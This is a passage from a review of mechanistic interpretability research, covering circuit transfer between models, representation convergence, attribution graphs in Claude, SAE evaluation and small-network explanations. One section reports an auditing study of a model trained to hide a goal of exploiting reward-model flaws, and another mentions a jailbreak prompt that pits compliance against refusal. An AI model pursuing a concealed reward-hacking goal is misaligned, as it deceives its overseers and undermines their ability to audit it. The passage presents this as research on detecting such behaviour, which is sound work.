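The importance of each step was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the final answer. It remained fairly stable as individual heads changed roles, and the larger models gave similar results. However, larger models had larger circuits, and the circuit in Pythia-160m, unlike those in other sizes, had no duplicate-token heads. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name had worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong one.

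Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied one family of models and tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow more algorithms. Later work supports their caution about families. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they compare the variants' activations and calculate:

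congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

Here p is how often two variants of the same model are more alike than variants of different models. If the models use the same algorithm, p should be about one half, which gives a congruity of 1. If variants of the same model are always more alike, p is 1 and congruity is 0.

On the Mary-and-John task, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one of the two families and 0.92 within the other. This matches earlier findings, made by hand, that each family uses much the same circuit at different sizes but the two families' circuits differ. Sun and Toneva had also checked the method on small networks they built to use six known algorithms. Real models may be less clear-cut than those networks, and a couple of Pythia models looked more like GPT-2 than expected. But if the result is right, someone who studied Pythia-160m could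 learn how a Pythia model more than ten times its size does this task without learning how GPT-2 does it.

### Neurons, features and directions in different networks

Everyone who studies a given model works with the same neurons, but another model's neurons may have little in common with them. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons in five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They matched each neuron with the one in each other version whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens. To get the excess correlation, they subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. In GPT-2 Small, about 4 per cent did.

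Those few neurons usually had clear meanings. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also compared five models, found that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80 per cent of them still recur at the next stage examined, and that removing them harms the model's predictions. The share of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found to recur across models depends on a threshold that they acknowledge has no principled basis. Their comparison also misses features that one model stores in a single neuron and another spreads over several. If neurons in recent models are as clean as Cammarata believes, more of them might recur, and someone should repeat the experiment on those models.

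SAE features from separately trained models also match only in part, which is unsurprising because features differ even between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided the problem by training a single list of features on four models at once, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. The shared list explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in activations as four separate SAEs did, and its descriptions could be used for all four models. The researchers could also add a new model without changing the list. Sharing a list would save a lot of labelling, but the training rewarded using the same features across models. The result therefore shows that one list can describe all four models, but doesn't show that each model would have yielded that list on its own.

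Directions have carried over more widely. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, worked with 11 models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran two models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map, a table of numbers that converts one model's activations into the other's. They then took a direction found in the first model, converted it, and used it in the second. One direction picked out correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and another separated positive from negative reviews. For the first, they calculated:

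recovery = (accuracy with the converted direction − accuracy without it) / (accuracy with the model's own direction − accuracy without it)

If a model's own direction raised its accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent and the converted one raised it to 70, recovery would be 75 per cent. Averaged over all pairs of models that qualified for each test, the results were:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Recovery on ARC | Accuracy on reviews |
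|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts like those in the test | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| School maths problems only | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |

The models' own directions got 89.5 per cent of the reviews right. TruthfulQA and ARC are sets of questions, and a negative figure means that the converted direction did worse than using no direction. The ordinary prompts included 600 questions from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the direction has to work on questions paired with answers. A map that doesn't cover that kind of input can't convert the direction properly. This probably explains why some earlier attempts to carry directions between models failed.

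These results are good evidence that quite different models represent correctness and sentiment in compatible ways. They are weaker evidence about mechanism, because a direction that identifies correct answers may play no part in producing them. Armstrong and colleagues also provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They took a direction that changes how one model behaves and transferred it to a second model, where it worked about as well as that model's own direction once the map between the models had suitable prompts.

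### Similar representations and similar mechanisms

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from the way researchers measured similarity. Many measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Their scores rise by chance when activations contain many numbers and the test has few items, so wide networks look more alike even if they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks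 have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's activations for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's for a sentence about boats. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled items and counted only similarity beyond what this produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. What remained was agreement about neighbours:

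overlap = average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks

With 1,001 items and k = 10, two networks would share an average of 1 per cent of each item's nearest neighbours by chance, however wide the networks are. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text agreed significantly on which items are close to each other, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

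*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that networks that perform better are more similar only by the measure based on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that a correlation between two networks cannot establish what either represents, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

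Even if networks do converge on similar representations, they may compute with them differently. The clock and pizza networks both placed numbers on circles but added them in different ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap between representation and computation in 16 language models given 800 reasoning problems. Their representations were most alike on problems they got wrong, perhaps because hard problems spread attention thinly, making activations more uniform. The similarity fell sharply when the models began to write their answers, and the information they shared had little effect on those answers. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input carry over to other architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits do not.

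A pattern may carry over from one network to another even when the specific circuits do not. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced circuits that AI agents use to write, read and manage stored information. In both the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 model families, the circuits for managing information became detectable at smaller model sizes than the circuits for writing and reading it. However, the researchers had to find the circuits separately in each family.

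### The level that carries over best

Information that researchers can read from activations has carried over across the widest range of models, although each pair of models needs its own map between activations. Of the claims about mechanisms, those about the steps of an algorithm have carried over best, at least within a model family, and those about particular heads, neurons and layers have carried over worst.

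Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split in two models for writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 concepts in the programming language Python and 57 in Rust, Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever the concept was present, but not when its keyword merely appeared in a comment or a name. Concepts with a larger share of such neurons in one model tended to have a larger share in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, so the best layers to probe in one model were not the best in the other.

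Very general descriptions carry over easily because they rule out little. The description of the Mary-and-John circuit as a series of steps is more useful. It still holds when heads change roles, and it is specific enough that Merullo and colleagues could use it to correct a model's errors on a different task, and that Sun and Toneva could tell GPT-2 from Pythia. If findings about mechanisms are accumulating, they are doing so at this level of description, but the evidence comes from a few simple tasks in rather old models.

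### Studying each model afresh

Trott argues that a theory of what carries over will still be useful once software can find circuits automatically, even though researchers could then analyse each new model from scratch instead of guessing what it shares with older ones. He gives two reasons. Such a theory would explain what makes models alike or different, so having one would itself be a sign of progress. Automatic analysis would also produce an enormous number of circuits, and researchers would need some framework to compare them.

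The objection is reasonable if the aim is to monitor one particular model. But if researchers analysed a thousand models and nothing they learned from the first 999 helped with the last, they would have a thousand lists of findings without a general understanding of neural networks. Transfer can also reduce the work of analysing each model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a way to predict one model's circuit from another's without a full search.

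Automatic methods are not yet reliable enough to be used alone either. When Li and Subramani used two of them to find heads and MLP blocks for the same task in the same model, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who used one method on an old model and the other on a new one could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the models.

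## Do explanations of parts combine into an account that predicts the whole?

Even if circuits carried over perfectly from one model to the next, researchers might still be unable to work out what those models will do. Their explanations might cover too little of the network (*coverage*). Explanations that are correct individually might fail when several mechanisms act together (*composition*). The whole account might also fit only the behaviour that researchers used to build it, and so be useless for *prediction*. Researchers can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

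### Tracing one answer through Claude

Interpretability researchers have mostly worked on small models. One of the boldest attempts to follow complete computations in a commercial one comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, one prompt at a time. For each prompt they built an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from the prompt to the answer:

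1. They trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features take the place of the MLP neurons. The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLPs do to their input instead of rewriting activations at one place.
2. They ran the prompt and added an *error node* wherever the replacement differed from the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much is missing.
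3. They copied the attention patterns from the original model and held them fixed.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped whatever contributed little.
5. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is:

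contribution = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on that prompt. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 2.

Claude correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features and the capital-name features both lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning.

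The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals, but the features for capitals in general hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The changed answers are the best evidence for the account. Some of the effects on other features were bound to match the graph because of how the researchers held activations fixed during the intervention.

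The method can also overturn researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes, though they had expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made Claude write a line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

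### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and the published diagrams simplify the graphs further. The researchers chose examples where the method had worked, and did not register their hypotheses in advance. The quarter is therefore a rough success rate for the method, and we can infer little from it about how much of Claude anyone understands.

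The graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because the method treats those patterns as fixed. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head moved it there. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to address this by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding the results to the graphs.

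Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a much lower figure in response to Cammarata's claim that most neurons are now understandable. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. *Media Monitor* gives no calculation for this figure, so it is best treated as an expert's impression.

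The estimates are hard to compare because they are percentages of different things. Lindsey and colleagues counted prompts on which they learned something, while Cammarata counted neurons whose activations make sense to a person. Someone could understand most neurons in Cammarata's sense and still, for nearly all of a model's behaviour, have no idea how those neurons combine to produce it. To compare methods, researchers need a measure that applies to the whole model.

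### Converting lost accuracy into lost training

One such measure starts from what happens when researchers run a model on its explanation. They replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them and see how much worse the model predicts text. Many papers have reported the result as a share of loss recovered:

recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, its average error in predicting the next token. L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L₀ is the loss when researchers set those activations to zero. Setting them to zero increases the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction gets a high score.

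Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, argued in 2024 that the extra loss should be converted into lost training compute instead. Loss falls slowly and predictably as developers spend more computation on training:

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. They can then ask how much computation a model needs to do only as well as the one with the SAE in it:

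C′/C = [(L − E) / (L_SAE − E)]^(1/α)

Suppose, as an invented example, that L is 2.0, L₀ is 10, E is 1.7 and α is 0.15:

| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 2.05 | 99.4% | 36% |
| 2.10 | 98.8% | 15% |

An SAE that recovers nearly 99 per cent of the loss can therefore discard most of what the model gained in the last stretch of training. Those gains matter to anyone who wants to understand why the best models are better than earlier ones.

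In 2024 OpenAI reported a conversion of this kind for its SAE with 16 million items. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. That figure concerned a single layer of a model that others have long since overtaken. In 2026 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire accepted a 2.9 per cent rise in error when they set weak neuron activations to zero. On the invented curve above, a rise of that size in the loss would leave the equivalent of 31 per cent of the compute. The true share depends on the curve for their model and could be quite different, but a small percentage rise in the loss can correspond to a large drop in equivalent compute.

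The conversion could make an SAE look worse than it is. A model with a slightly wrong reconstruction in one layer isn't really like a smaller model, because its later layers receive activations unlike those in training and may process them badly. The conversion can also make an SAE look better than it is, because a perfect reconstruction would show no loss of compute even if it were made of millions of features that no one has interpreted.

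### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Researchers can train models to be easier to explain, rather than explaining existing ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few enough connections that following all of them is practical.

One task was to finish a piece of Python code by closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron near the start of the network detects quotation marks of either kind, and another neuron's activation is positive for one kind and negative for the other. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which identifies the mark's type. The researchers tested such circuits by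 fixing everything outside them at its average value and checking that the model could still do the task.

This is close to what reverse engineers have long wanted, a complete path with a readable role for every part. At a given size, though, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improved this tradeoff, with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. But the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

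Each circuit also explains only one simple task. A model that writes a whole program has to track quotation marks, variable names and indentation at once, and understanding the circuit for each task doesn't necessarily explain how the circuits share the network.

### Several mechanisms at once

Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating in Claude on almost every prompt. Sometimes their results combine simply, as in addition, where one set of features estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, the answer is somewhere in the nineties and ends in 5, so it must be 95. Someone who understood each mechanism separately could predict this answer.

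In other cases, the mechanisms compete. On one jailbreak prompt, some features promoted complying with the request while others promoted refusing it, and the outcome depended on their relative strength. Researchers need to measure these strengths, as well as describe each mechanism, to predict the outcome.

Leaving small contributions out of an explanation is risky, because a small contribution can decide the outcome when the alternatives are close. For example, a model that had learned to favour chocolate in recipes answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in soup. A graph of the features that contributed to this answer included a path through features for the model's hidden goal, but most of the support came from features for cooking in general, such as herbs. A reader might have dismissed the hidden-goal path because it was weak, yet suppressing its features changed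 the answer to "vegetables".

Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is massive complexity, even in fairly simple contexts. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that large models are complex systems. But the addition circuits show that at least some of the complexity divides into parts that people can understand separately.

### Predicting a tiny network's accuracy

Hilton proposes a test of whether knowledge of a network's parts explains the whole. The explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs.

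The smallest of Hilton's examples reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and reports the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller. It has 10 parameters and two hidden neurons. In an ideal version, which Hilton wrote by hand, the neurons finish with these values:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

n₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

x₀ is smaller if n₁ is positive, and x₁ is smaller if n₂ is positive. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in some cases it multiplies x₀ and x₁ by amounts that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. From the size of this mismatch, Hilton calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate that precisely would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

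Hilton also has a test for *full* understanding that penalises long lists. It counts, in bits, how many surprising facts about the weights an explanation has to check. For this network the total is about 40:

- 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights
- 4 bits for which of two numbers is larger in each of four cases
- 22 bits for two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2¹¹

An explanation passes if this total, plus any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no greater than the number of bits that training needed to select the network. Checking every case separately works for 10 parameters, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a larger network, such an explanation would soon be longer than the weights themselves.

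The network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Hilton and colleagues understand some of its 16 neurons quite well. Each time the network reads a new number x, two of them change as follows:

new n₂ ≈ n₂ + n₄

new n₄ ≈ max(0, x − n₂ − n₄)

Neurons n₂ and n₄ together keep a running maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, n₂ is 3, the largest number before the latest one, and n₄ is 2, the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three other neurons build on these two. One measures the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. The other two do the same but leave one particular recent number out of the maximum. This is useful because, when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

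Hilton's group used this idea to write a 22-neuron network that is right 99 per cent of the time. This passes the test that Lillicrap and Kording proposed, which is to write a working network without training it. But the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and small errors in the description of each neuron grow as one neuron feeds into another, so the researchers cannot calculate the 95.3 per cent. Testing the network on 10,000 random inputs takes almost no time and would estimate that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points.

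In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk (Hilton, 2026), the target was still to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation, and this was still surprisingly hard. This is the clearest evidence that good explanations of parts can fail to combine, because the network is tiny, its task is exactly defined, and nobody disputes what the five neurons do.

This standard may be too strict for some purposes. Researchers who want to know whether a model plans its rhymes don't need to predict its exact loss. But many proposed uses of interpretability involve rare failures, and a small error in the account can be larger than the failure rate they are trying to estimate.

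### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had tried an even stricter version in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Their small transformers read a few numbers and had to output the largest. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding.

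A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, which in these networks is an attention head that gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If someone can show from the weights that the largest number always gets enough attention to outweigh the others, that one argument covers many inputs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, or both.

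The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and proofs based on more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later used the same idea to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations. This test is unusually objective because a vague or mistaken explanation produces a poor guarantee.

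The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues called *structureless* error, the small differences between the real weights and the tidy pattern in the explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst case. If 100 small errors could each shift a score by up to 0.01, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, in case they all push the same way. If their signs are random, the typical total is nearer 0.1. With many layers, the worst case soon becomes too extreme for the guarantee to be useful, even if the explanation is essentially right.

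ARC therefore looks for estimates rather than proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of how this could eventually help with powerful models. Researchers would monitor training for structure as it forms, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model fails catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They would not need an example of the failure. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations. A million test conversations would most likely all look fine, but an estimate from the weights could in principle reveal the risk. This is still a plan, and the network with 432 parameters is one of the obstacles to carrying it out.

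### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can also test predictions about large models without calculating anything, if someone else knows the answer and keeps it secret. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a goal it would not reveal. The goal was to get high scores from *reward models*, which rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. One of these supposed flaws was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it.

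Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also studied the model's behaviour and searched its training data. The game therefore shows that access to the weights and training data helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. Four teams and one model are also a small sample.

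The teams' findings do help predict the model's behaviour. Knowing that it does whatever it believes reward models favour makes it possible to predict many habits besides putting chocolate in recipes, including some that training never rewarded. The model did exploit reward-model flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. However, this prediction is based on the model's goal, much like the predictions people make about each other, and requires no knowledge of its circuits.

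Lindsey and colleagues later connected the goal with mechanisms inside such a model. Features for the reward models' flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, though the researchers had expected them to be active only where the flaws were relevant. These features also received direct input from features that mark user-assistant conversations. The training had apparently tied the goal to the assistant character. This finding deepened the earlier one, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

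### A workspace shared by many circuits

Most of this work starts from single features, neurons or prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers proposed an account of how a whole model is organised. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a small workspace that all of them can read.

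To look for something similar, the researchers used the J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap later used to read what neurons write. The averaged effects it relies on cover later tokens as well as the current one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the state of the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is that token or any later one. The average runs over a thousand prompts. It removes effects that depend on one context and keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a certain word, now or later. The result is one direction v_i for each token in the vocabulary. The *J-space* consists of the points that a few of these directions can produce:

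h = Σ_i c_i v_i, with every c_i ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

The researchers acknowledge that the limit k is somewhat arbitrary. Without a limit, the directions could combine to produce almost any activation, so the J-space would be no different from the rest of the stream.

The researchers had selected these directions only because they correspond to words the model might say, but suppressing the J-space also affected the model's reasoning. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The directions also connected to the model's weights more broadly than other directions did, in both earlier and later layers, as one would expect of a format that many circuits share. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, those from the middle layers showed abstract concepts, and those from the last layers reflected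 the next token.

Unlike the discovery of another circuit, this finding relates many circuits to one another by describing a common format in which they exchange results. It could explain why an intermediate idea such as "Texas" is available for several operations. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the human workspace, see several close similarities to that workspace. They are not entirely outside judges, since they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic while it was still revising the work, partly in response to their questions.

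The account is an incomplete description of the whole model. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. The researchers do not claim that the model has the brain's whole architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors and, within one pass, no loops that would let a workspace send information back to them. The J-lens also did poorly in the attempt to replicate it on GPT-2, so the organisation may be weaker or harder to detect in small models.

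The account did, however, lead to a surprising prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the original situations improved, even though they had not directly trained it to behave better there. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

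A simpler explanation is that training on ethical statements improves a model's behaviour in general, with or without a workspace. The removal experiment is evidence against this, but removing a model's concept of honesty might worsen its behaviour however it had been trained. One could test this by removing the same concepts from the model as it was before the extra training. If its behaviour worsened just as much, the case for the workspace would be weaker.

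The account also predicted only that behaviour would improve, not by how much or in which situations. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know both.
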